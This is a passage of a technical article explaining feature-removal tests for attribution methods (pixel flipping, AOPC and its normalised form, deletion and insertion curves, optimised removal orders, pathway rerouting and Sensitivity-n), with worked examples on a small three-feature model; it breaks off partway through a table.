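# Testing Feature Importance by Removing Features: Deletion Tests, Sensitivity-n, Remove-and-Retrain and Related Protocols

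## What a feature-removal test does

A feature-removal test checks an explanation of a machine-learning model. The explanation gives each feature of an input an attribution score, a number that represents the feature's contribution to the model's output. A feature is any part of the input that can be removed, such as a pixel or patch of an image, a word in a sentence, an edge in a graph, or a column in a table. The test removes features according to their scores and measures how the output changes. If the model's confidence that a photograph shows a fire engine stays the same after the highest-scored pixels are removed, there is reason to doubt the scores.

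Developers use attribution scores to find faults in a model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a doctor, who might use them to see which part of a scan led to a predicted condition. Dozens of methods produce such scores, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean they ranked the features in the same order. Removal tests are a common basis for choosing among the methods.

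### Scores without an answer key

For an input $x$ with $N$ features, an attribution method returns scores $R_1, \dots, R_N$ for one target output, usually the probability of a class or its logit (the class score before normalisation). Many methods give signed scores, where a positive score marks a feature that supports the output and a negative score marks one that opposes it. For instance, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) found that the blank gap at the top of a handwritten 4 counted for the class "4" and against the class "9".

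Good attribution scores are faithful to the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. For attribution scores, faithfulness means how well they reflect what the output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because if they understood the model, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, people cannot write down the correct scores for others to use. Checking whether users work better with the explanation does not measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions even though the highlights would have nothing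 to do with how the model reached its answer.

A hand-drawn outline of the object is an unreliable answer key for images, because a model may also rely on the surroundings, such as the leaf a butterfly sits on, or on empty space. When Bach and colleagues inverted high-scoring pixels that lay outside the strokes of a digit, the prediction for the correct class fell fast. An outline of the digit would have counted those scores as mistakes. Inspecting the heatmap, the picture of the scores, has a related weakness. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that an odd heatmap may come from a bad explanation of a sound model or from a good explanation of a bad one, and the viewer cannot tell which.

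Linear models are an exception, because anyone can read the contributions off the coefficients. An experimenter can also build artificial data in which the informative features are known. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) did this with 16 columns, only four of which carried information about the label. Even then, the experimenter knows which features are informative, but not necessarily which ones a network trained on the data uses.

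### The attribution methods in brief

The simplest score is the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) takes the derivative of the class score with respect to the input image, which gives the effect of a very small change in each pixel. The gradient can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the whole output is due to $x$.

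Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) explain how this differs from the gradient alone, using a model of future capital, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, with investments of \$100,000 in $x_1$ and \$1,000 in $x_2$. The gradient ranks $x_2$ first, which is the right ranking for deciding where to invest the next dollar. Gradient times input assigns \$105,000 to $x_1$ and \$10,000 to $x_2$, correctly showing how much each current investment contributes to the total.

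Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, starts from a reference input $x'$, such as a black image, and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the actual input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness.

*SmoothGrad* (2017) adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their gradient maps. The squared variant squares each map before averaging. Squaring removes the sign, so a pixel whose gradient varies between large positive and large negative values gets a high score, while in the plain average those values cancel. *Grad-CAM* (2016) applies to convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of its time. It uses the gradients flowing into the last convolutional layer, which has far fewer positions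 than the image has pixels, so it produces a coarse map of regions.

Occlusion scores features without using gradients. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square over the image and watching the classifier's output. Ancona and colleagues instead set one feature at a time to zero and use the resulting drop in output as its score. This takes one run of the model per feature, which is slow for images. Patch size also affects the result. In one of their examples, only the larger patches brought out the main subject.

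Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. One removes the features one at a time until none is left, credits each with the drop in output when it is removed, and averages each feature's credit over all possible orders. With $n$ features there are $n!$ orders, so in practice people sample orders or use other approximations. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, a framework based on these values.

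### The shared procedure

Removal tests differ a good deal in detail, but nearly all of them follow the same steps.

1. Run the attribution method on an input to get a score for each feature.
2. Use the scores to choose which features to remove. The usual orders are most-relevant-first, from the highest score down, and least-relevant-first, from the lowest up. Some tests draw groups at random instead and add up the scores in each group. The record of what went from one input is its mask.
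3. Put a replacement value where each removed feature was: zero, a mean, a blur, a generated fill. Many papers call this value the baseline. Most models have no setting for "absent", so something has to stand there, and the altered input may look like nothing in the training data (a distribution shift).
4. Measure the change in the target output, or in accuracy over a test set. In some tests a newly trained model takes the place of the original before this step.
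5. Average over many inputs, and repeat any step that involves chance.
6. Do it all again with a random control, a ranking made without looking at the model.

The random-order control is there because removing almost anything from an input does some damage, and only the damage beyond that is evidence for the scores. Some scores fail this comparison. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) tested gradient heatmaps on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, and found that removing features in gradient order lowered the classifier's score less than removing them in random order. Hooker and colleagues added an edge-detecting filter as a control that is harder to beat by accident. Like random ordering, the filter doesn't use the model, but it picks out contours, as many heatmaps do.

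The procedure goes back to an experiment by Bach and colleagues on handwritten digits. Their pixels ran from −1 for white to 1 for black, so they could flip a pixel by multiplying it by −1. Flipping the highest-scored pixels first made the prediction for the true digit fall sharply, while flipping those with scores near zero made it fall slowly. Pixels in photographs have no such natural opposite, and Bach and colleagues note that a grey box hides a flower but not a grey road. Samek and colleagues extended the idea to colour images and to any way of destroying a region. They tested unchanged classifiers on 5,040 images from each of three datasets, filling blocks of 9 by 9 pixels with random values and repeating the process ten times to average out the randomness.

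Several attribution methods also work by removing features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, count 26 of them, including occlusion and SHAP, and describe each by how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it turns the results into scores. A method can therefore calculate the same quantity that a test measures. Single-feature occlusion with zeros perfectly predicts the effect of setting single features to zero, because its scores are defined as that effect. Doing well on this test is no evidence that the method would do well on any other.

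### Three questions that look alike

Suppose a model forecasts ice-cream sales from a table with two columns for the same temperature, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit, and training happened to put all the weight on Celsius. Whether the Celsius column is important depends on which of three things the person asking wants to know.

One question is whether this trained model's output, on this input, depends on the feature. It depends on Celsius but not on Fahrenheit, which can be checked by replacing each value in turn and running the model without retraining it. Tests like this are fixed-model tests, and the standard one is deletion in order of importance, as Bach and Samek and their colleagues practised it. It uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change the result.

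Anyone who uses the scores for more than ranking also needs to know whether they predict the size of the effect. A method that scored three features 10, 9 and 8 would rank them correctly even if removing each one changed the output by 10, 1 and 0.1 respectively. Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues introduced, tests this prediction by comparing the summed scores of groups of $n$ features with the change in output from removing each whole group. The model again stays fixed, but the order of the features no longer decides the result.

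Retraining tests, such as ROAR (remove and retrain) by Hooker and colleagues, instead measure whether a model can still learn the label from the remaining data. If we delete the Celsius column from every row and train a new model, it will learn from the Fahrenheit column and forecast as well as the old one. The result is about the information in the data. Any conclusion about the original model is an inference because, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the model being evaluated is no longer the one the scores were meant to explain.

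The Celsius column shows how easily the answers can be confused. A researcher who saw no loss in performance after retraining without Celsius might wrongly conclude that the original model ignored it, and one who saw the original model fail without Celsius might wrongly conclude that no other column carried the same information. Such redundancy is common. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, and film reviewers usually state their verdict more than once.

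### A model with three features

Redundancy can also sit inside the model's own formula, and then two sound methods may contradict each other. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$$

at the input $(1, 1, 1)$, with 0 as the replacement value. The output is $1 + 0.4 = 1.4$, and with all three features removed it is 0.

Occlusion scores each feature by how much the output drops when that feature alone is removed. Without $x_1$ the output is $\max(0, 1) + 0.4 = 1.4$, the same as before, so $x_1$ scores 0. By symmetry, $x_2$ also scores 0. Without $x_3$ the output drops by 0.4 to 1, so the occlusion scores are $(0, 0, 0.4)$.

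For the Shapley values, go through the six orders in which the features can disappear and note the drop at each removal.

| Order of removal | Drop at $x_1$ | Drop at $x_2$ | Drop at $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| $x_2, x_1, x_3$ | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| $x_2, x_3, x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| $x_3, x_2, x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
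| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Whichever of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is removed later is credited with the whole drop of 1, and each is the later one in half of the orders. The Shapley values are $(0.5, 0.5, 0.4)$.

So $x_3$ is the most important feature by occlusion and the least important by Shapley values, and neither method is wrong. Occlusion correctly measures the effect of removing any one feature, but its scores add up to only 0.4, which leaves 1.0 of the output unattributed. The Shapley values account for the full 1.4, including the 1.0 lost when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are removed together, but they assign 0.5 to each of those features even though removing either one alone changes nothing. Sundararajan and colleagues describe the same difficulty with $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, using a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller value,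 while Shapley values split it evenly, and the researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

The conflict comes from the interaction between features. If the maximum were replaced with a sum, occlusion and Shapley values would agree on every feature. Ancona and colleagues prove a similar result for occlusion and several gradient-based methods, which all give the same scores on a linear model. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heatmap explanations and their erasure tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, though they do not endorse this assumption. The maximum violates it.

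Ancona and colleagues took a trained network that reads handwritten digits and removed pixels one at a time from an image of a zero. They did this once in the order given by occlusion and once in the order given by Integrated Gradients, whose scores, like Shapley values, add up to the whole change in output. At first the occlusion order changed the output faster, but from about the twentieth pixel on, the Integrated Gradients order had changed it more. Integrated Gradients had given high scores to the empty middle of the zero, where, Ancona and colleagues suggest, no single pixel matters much but losing several together does.

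## Removing features in order from a fixed model

The two curves for the handwritten zero crossed, so neither attribution method was ahead throughout. To compare methods over thousands of images, a tester has to reduce each curve to one number, and the choice of summary can change which method ranks first.

### Pixel flipping and AOPC

The basic test is pixel flipping. As *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes it, the tester alters the pixel with the $k$-th highest score at step $k$, then plots the model's output, averaged over the test images, against $k$. A ranking is better if it makes the output fall faster.

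Samek and colleagues wrote this down for regions of any size. Let $r_1, \dots, r_L$ be the regions from the highest score down, and let $g$ be the operation that destroys one region. The altered images are

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\big),$$

and the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f\big(x^{(0)}\big) - f\big(x^{(k)}\big) \Big\rangle ,$$

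where the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. Each term of the sum is the total drop after $k$ removals. The effect of the first region is therefore present in $L$ terms and the effect of the last in only one, which is why an order that starts with the most influential regions has a large AOPC.

Samek and colleagues used AOPC to compare three kinds of heatmap. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the largest AOPC on all three datasets, followed by deconvolution and then gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method of Bach and colleagues, passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer until it reaches the pixels. Deconvolution is a backward pass that discards negative evidence. The margins over random order were much wider on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects, than on the two collections of scenes.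 Samek and colleagues explain that a cluttered scene contains evidence almost everywhere, so random removal does nearly as much damage as removal in the heatmap's order. A narrow margin over random order may therefore be due to the images rather than the quality of the heatmap.

For the three-feature model from the previous section, $\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, the Shapley order removes $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, and the output goes 1.4, 1.4, 0.4, 0. The drops from the starting value are 0, 0, 1.0 and 1.4, and their average is the AOPC, 0.60. The occlusion order removes $x_3$ first, the output goes 1.4, 1.0, 1.0, 0, and the AOPC is $(0 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.4)/4 = 0.55$. The last row of the table averages over all six possible orders, which is what a random control would approach.

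| Order | AOPC after one removal | After two | After all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley ($x_1, x_2, x_3$) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Occlusion ($x_3, x_1, x_2$) | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Average of all orders | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

The columns use the same scores and differ only in when the test stops. Occlusion wins if the test stops after one removal and loses if it goes any further. A tester who stopped after one would conclude that Shapley values are worse than random, because removing $x_1$ has no effect while $x_2$ is still there.

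### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed an attribution method for image classifiers that needs access only to the model's inputs and outputs. They evaluated it with two curves that later attribution papers widely adopted. For the deletion curve, described in their supplement, the tester sets the next $N$ pixels in the ranking to zero, records the class probability, and repeats until the whole image is zero. For the insertion curve, the tester starts from an image in which every pixel has its replacement value and restores the original pixels from the highest-scored down. Each score is the area under its curve, and a better method has a lower deletion score and a higher insertion score.

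Write $S_k$ for the features chosen in the first $k$ of $n$ steps, $x_{\setminus S}$ for the input with the features in $S$ replaced, and $x_S$ for the input with everything except $S$ replaced. Up to the treatment of the end points,

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f\big(x_{\setminus S_k}\big), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} f\big(x_{S_k}\big).$$

When AOPC and the deletion score use the same steps and stopping point, AOPC equals the original output minus the deletion score. The two measures then always rank methods identically, so reporting both adds nothing to the comparison. In the three-feature model, the original output is 1.4 and the Shapley order has a deletion score of 0.80, so its AOPC is $1.4 - 0.80 = 0.60$.

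Insertion measures whether the top features are enough to restore the prediction, whereas deletion measures whether the prediction holds without them. If both tests use the same replacement value, insertion is equivalent to deletion in the opposite order. Restoring features from the highest score down produces the same inputs as removing them from the lowest score up, but in reverse. Wang and Wang (2024) prove this equivalence in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*.

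On a linear model, the choice between deletion and insertion hardly matters, because *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows by derivation that the optimal rankings for deletion are also optimal for insertion. Redundancy breaks this agreement. In the three-feature model, the best ranking for insertion is $x_2, x_3, x_1$. Restoring $x_2$ brings back 1.0, restoring $x_3$ adds the remaining 0.4, and $x_1$ comes last because it adds nothing once $x_2$ is present. The insertion score is 0.95, the highest of the six orders. Deleting in the same order gives an AOPC of 0.45, the lowest of the six, because $x_1$ keeps the maximum at 1 until the last step. A ranking must list both copies of the redundant information early to score well on deletion, but should list only one of them early to score well on insertion.

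Real networks also produce such reversals. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, tested eleven existing attribution methods on ImageNet with two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score on both networks. On VGG16 it scored 0.039 for deletion and 0.098 for insertion, while Grad-CAM scored 0.102 and 0.453. This is possibly because Integrated Gradients picks out scattered pixels. Zeroing them may disrupt the network's prediction through distribution shift, but inserting them on a black background shows very little of the object.

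Some testers combine the two curves by subtracting the area under the most-relevant-first curve from the area under the least-relevant-first curve. Wang and Wang include this difference among the variants they study because an important feature should both lower the output when removed and preserve it when kept. In the three-feature model, the difference is 0.05 for the Shapley ranking, −0.05 for the occlusion ranking, and 0 for the ranking that is best at insertion. The difference is higher for a ranking that compromises between the two halves of the test, and it doesn't show which half a method failed.

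### Step size, stopping point and target output

Removing one pixel at a time from an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes 50,176 runs of the model, so testers remove pixels in batches or patches. Even with 100 patches per image, Samek and colleagues needed about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation for two configurations of their test. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) gives another reason to use patches with image classifiers that work from local descriptors, which are numerical summaries of small overlapping areas. Changing one pixel means recalculating every descriptor that covers it, and usually none of them changes enough to affect the prediction. Wang and Wang found that larger patches also reduce the distribution shift and make the removal order less noisy. However, patches make the test coarser, so it cannot distinguish two methods that disagree only about pixels inside a patch.

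Papers also differ in how much they remove. Samek and colleagues removed 15.7% of each image. A test on text classifiers in *Double Trouble* (2021) stops after 20% of the tokens, and Petsiuk and colleagues continue until nothing is left. Stopping early limits the comparison to the features that the method ranked highest, and Samek and colleagues argue that the order of the irrelevant ones is of little interest. But redundant features may show their effect only after the early stop, as $x_1$ and $x_2$ do. Removing everything captures that effect, but it also includes many steps at which the image is mostly gone. Samek and colleagues plotted AOPC against $L$ so that readers could see whether the order of the methods changed as more of the image was removed.

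The shape of the curve depends on whether the target output is a logit or a probability. Suppose a two-class model gives the predicted class a logit of 8 and the other class a logit of 0, so the predicted class has a probability of 0.9997. Three features are then removed in turn, and each removal lowers the first logit by 3. The probability falls to 0.993, then 0.881, then 0.269. The three features matter equally when the output is the logit, but when it is the probability, the first hardly matters and the third accounts for most of the drop because it was removed last.

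A probability also depends on the other classes. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, prove that a feature can raise the logit of a class and still lower its probability, if it raises the logits of the other classes more. An attribution method that explains the logit would correctly give this feature a positive score, but a test on the probability would count that score as an error. Logits, however, have no common scale, so a few images with very large logits can dominate the average. Many papers use probabilities. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), for example, takes the score after softmax (the function that converts logits to probabilities) for both deletion and insertion. The tester should use the output that the attribution scores were calculated for.

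### Why AOPC differs between models

So far the model has stayed the same while the attribution methods changed. Researchers also use AOPC the other way round, to argue that one model is easier to explain than another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show why this fails, starting with two linear models of four features:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4 .$$

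When every feature is 1, both models output 1 and the coefficients are the correct attribution scores. Removing features in the correct order lowers the output of $f_1$ by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.0 in total, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, and the second has the higher AOPC only because $f_2$ relies mainly on one feature. (Edin and colleagues divide by the number of removals and leave out the zero at the start. By that convention the Shapley order in the three-feature model has an AOPC of 0.80 instead of 0.60, so values from different papers may not match even on the same model.)

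Interactions between features change the limits further. Edin and colleagues add two models in which features act in pairs. In the table, $x_1 \lor x_2$ is 1 if at least one of the two features is present, and $x_1 \land x_2$ is 1 only if both are.

| Model, with every feature equal to 1 | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
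| $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible order on the last model has a higher AOPC than the best possible order on the model above it, so someone comparing the two scores would prefer the worse explanation.

The highest possible AOPC also varies between trained networks. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, it averaged about 0.3 for one language model and about 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first model but poor for the second.

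Normalised AOPC rescales each score by the limits for that model and that input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\text{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \text{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}} .$$

The normalised score runs from 0 for the worst order to 1 for the best. In the three-feature model, the limits before normalisation are 0.45 and 0.60, so the Shapley order scores 1 and the occlusion order 0.67. A random order would average 0.56, so a score of 0.67 may not be enough to pass.

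Trying every order to find the limits takes $N!$ calculations for $N$ features, which is feasible only for very short inputs. For longer inputs, Edin and colleagues use a beam search, which builds orders one feature at a time and keeps the best $B$ partial orders at each step. They run the search once for the upper limit and once for the lower. This takes on the order of $B N^2$ runs of the model, compared with $N$ for plain AOPC. A beam of 5 was enough on most of their datasets, and a text of 512 tokens then took about ten minutes on a data-centre GPU. The news dataset needed a beam of 1,000. They suspect that several words in these articles must be removed together before the output changes, but they did not verify this.

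They tested twelve language models and eight attribution methods on five text datasets, removing features in both orders (the section on text covers the text versions, comprehensiveness and sufficiency). For each dataset they compared the rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The rankings of attribution methods barely changed, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.99. The rankings of models changed much more, with correlations from 0.25, on the news data with the most relevant words removed first, to 1.0 in one other case. Edin and colleagues conclude that plain AOPC is adequate for ranking methods on one model, though they caution that they covered too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions. They recommend normalising for any comparison between models, even if the models differ only in the random seed used for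 training.

Edin and colleagues also list eleven published studies that compared models by raw AOPC, several of which claimed that a particular way of training or building a model makes it more interpretable. They did not recalculate those results, so nobody knows how many of the eleven rankings would change. The same doubt applies to older work by Samek and colleagues, who found that AOPC rose along with accuracy as a network trained on small images, and took this as a sign that better networks have more meaningful heatmaps. The limits of AOPC may also have shifted during training, so the rise alone does not establish that the heatmaps became more meaningful.

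Developers can deliberately train a model to improve its deletion score. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) adds deletion and insertion scores to the training objective, so the model learns to lose confidence quickly when its highest-scored features are removed. This may be a useful property, but it means that changing the model can improve the deletion score even when the attribution method stays the same.

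Normalisation did not remove all the differences between models. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalised score of 0.75 for one model trained on film reviews and 0.44 for another. Edin and colleagues suggest that the second model combines words in ways that a separate score for each word cannot express.

### Optimising the deletion score

If the deletion score depends only on the order of removal, one can skip the attribution method and search for the best order directly. Wang and Wang do this in a framework they call TRACE. They minimise

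$$\sum_{k=0}^{d} f\big(x_{\setminus S_k}\big)$$

over all $d!$ orders of the $d$ features, and they prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. A grid of only 7 by 7 patches already has about $6 \times 10^{62}$ orders.

A greedy search removes whichever feature lowers the output most, then tests all the remaining features again. This finds the best order when contributions add up, as in a linear model. It fails on the three-feature model because removing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone does nothing, so it removes $x_3$ first and ends with the occlusion order and an AOPC of 0.55 instead of 0.60. Wang and Wang therefore prefer simulated annealing, which repeatedly swaps two features in the order and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. However, they report that the greedy search still scored significantly better than every existing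 attribution method they tried.

Wang and Wang call the optimised orders "principled explanations" because they represent the exact effect of feature deletion on the model's predictions. They use these orders to study the test itself. Earlier researchers had checked a removal test by seeing whether it ranked a few familiar attribution methods consistently. Wang and Wang consider this circular, because the test is supposed to evaluate those methods. Cai and colleagues view the same work less favourably, arguing that the optimised orders maximise the change in prediction and depart from the purpose of an explanation, which is to reflect how the model behaves.

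On both readings, the optimised order is the sequence of removals that lowers this output fastest with this replacement value. Whether it also explains the original prediction depends on whether the model processes a half-erased image the way it processes the whole one, and the deletion score contains no information about that. So an attribution method that scores worse than the optimised order does not necessarily give a worse explanation, and a new method that beats its rivals on deletion may just be a better optimiser.

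### Pathway rerouting

Zhang and McMillan examined the network's internal features to see whether optimising the insertion score leads to what they call pathway rerouting. This happens when the altered image restores the original prediction through internal features that contributed little to that prediction on the intact image.

The optimiser, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), leaves the model fixed and adjusts five masks, which replace from 10% to 90% of the image, to maximise the logit of the target class. The masks are soft, so a pixel can be partly replaced, and nested, so each smaller selection of kept pixels lies inside the next larger one. Averaging the masks gives a single ranking of pixels, which is then evaluated with the ordinary insertion test.

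On ImageNet, EQO reached an insertion score of 0.729 with VGG16 and 0.849 with ResNet50, while the best of the eleven existing methods reached 0.487 and 0.566. However, EQO's heatmaps consisted of small fragments that looked nothing like an object. In a sample of 100 images, the largest connected piece made up on average 2.4% of the highlighted pixels.

To find out whether the prediction still came from the original features, Zhang and McMillan first identified those features. A convolutional network's later layers consist of channels, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Starting from the intact image, they switched off channels in the last feature block one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowered the target probability most, until the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with these channels switched off throughout and calculated

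$$\rho = \frac{\text{insertion score with the channels off}}{\text{insertion score with the network intact}} .$$

If an attribution map restores the prediction through the original channels, $\rho$ should be well below 1. Over 3,000 images, the existing methods had values between 0.335 and 0.457. EQO had 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet50, so it kept about four fifths of its score without the channels that had supported the original prediction. As a control, Zhang and McMillan switched off the same number of randomly chosen channels on VGG16. $\rho$ stayed above 0.99 for every method, so the number of missing channels does not explain the lower values.

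They also compared the activations in the last feature block during insertion with those for the intact image. EQO's mean squared difference on VGG16 was 3.619, compared with 0.573 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. Cosine similarity, which compares the direction of the activations and ignores their size, gives weaker evidence. EQO's similarity on VGG16 was 0.344, but Integrated Gradients had a lower similarity, 0.260, and an unremarkable $\rho$ of 0.357. Dissimilar activations alone therefore don't prove rerouting.

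In one test, Zhang and McMillan started from an entirely black image and ran the optimiser towards each of the 999 ImageNet categories that the model did not already predict for it. They counted how often the finished perturbation made the target category the top prediction. A black image contains no evidence for a goldfish or a fire engine, but the replacement value was not black, so the mask could form a pattern by replacing some pixels and leaving others. EQO produced the target category in 92.8% to 100% of attempts on five convolutional networks, and in 99.5% on DeiT-Small, a transformer. At least part of the optimiser's effect therefore came from the shape of the mask rather than the content of the photograph.

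As a remedy they propose ClipGrad, a filter that blocks any optimisation step that would push an internal activation further from its value on the intact image. Its strictest version lowered the success rate on black images to 0.1% and $\rho$ on VGG16 to 0.360, within the range of the eleven existing methods. The insertion score fell from 0.729 to 0.512, still higher than any of theirs. One check is not enough, because another version of the filter had a normal-looking $\rho$ of 0.424 on VGG16 but produced the requested category from a black image 95.2% of the time.

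Zhang and McMillan built EQO without constraints to find out what a high insertion score can hide, and the methods people use did not behave like it. Even extremal perturbation, which also optimises a mask but keeps it smooth, differed from EQO, with a $\rho$ of 0.368 on VGG16. The experiment is therefore a reason to distrust a record insertion score from a new method that searches for masks freely, but not to overturn an existing ranking of, say, Grad-CAM against SmoothGrad. The ordinary deletion test would have raised the same suspicion with less work, since EQO's deletion scores on ImageNet, 0.185 and 0.207, were worse than those of all eleven existing methods.

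The evidence is thinner outside convolutional networks. On DeiT-Small, where the test masks image patches instead of channels, EQO had a ratio of 0.453, and two established methods had slightly higher ratios of 0.467 and 0.462. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that $\rho$ can rank methods but there is no threshold for calling a method unfaithful, and that setting a channel to zero may put the network in an unnatural state. When they used the channel's mean instead, some ratios rose above 1. EQO kept its advantage over the strictest ClipGrad version when they used a blurred copy of the image for the replacement values, but they did not try values designed to keep the altered image realistic, which might constrain the optimiser more.

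## Comparing scores with the effect of removing random groups

Sensitivity-n, the test by Ancona and colleagues, removes random groups of features and checks how well the scores predict the drop in output for each group. In deletion and insertion tests, the attribution method being tested determines which features are removed together. Because Sensitivity-n chooses the groups at random, a method cannot do well just by finding one sequence of removals that the model handles badly.

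### The exact property

Let $S$ be a group of $n$ features. A set of scores satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every group of that size,

$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}).$$

The left side is the predicted drop and the right side is the actual drop. The original experiments replaced removed features with zero.

When $n$ equals the total number of features, the only group contains every feature, so the equation becomes completeness, which Integrated Gradients satisfies by design. When $n = 1$, each feature's score must equal the drop from removing it alone, so occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 on every model.

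No scores can satisfy every $n$ on the three-feature model $\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$. Removing $x_1$ alone or $x_2$ alone does not change the output, so $n = 1$ requires $R_1 = R_2 = 0$. Removing both lowers the output by 1, so $n = 2$ requires $R_1 + R_2 = 1$.

Scores can satisfy the condition for $n = 2$ alone. The three pairs give the equations $R_1 + R_2 = 1$, $R_1 + R_3 = 0.4$ and $R_2 + R_3 = 0.4$, whose only solution is $(0.5, 0.5, -0.1)$. This solution gives $x_3$ a negative score, even though $x_3$ raises the output by 0.4 whatever else is present. An exact match at one group size therefore does not guarantee that the individual scores make sense.

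The same conflict arises whenever features interact. Sensitivity-1 fixes every score at its occlusion value, so the larger sizes can hold only if removing a group always changes the output by the sum of the changes from removing each member alone. With $N$ features, $N$ scores must predict the effects of removing $2^N - 1$ groups. Ancona and colleagues prove that occlusion and the four gradient-based methods they studied all satisfy every $n$ only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task. Occlusion alone can also satisfy every $n$ on a nonlinear model if each feature contributes separately to the output, as in $x_1^2 + x_2$.

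### The correlation curve

The property cannot hold exactly for most networks, so Ancona and colleagues measure how closely the two sides of the equation vary together. For each $n$, they draw 100 random groups of features from an input, with every feature equally likely to be included. They then calculate the Pearson correlation between the summed scores and the drops. The correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and near 0 if there is no linear relationship. They average the correlation over about a thousand inputs and plot it against $n$, from a single feature up to about 80% of them. *AttributionLab* (2023) applies the procedure to artificial images with known answers.

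The three-feature model is small enough to list every group.

| Group removed | Drop in output | Sum of occlusion scores | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $x_3$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
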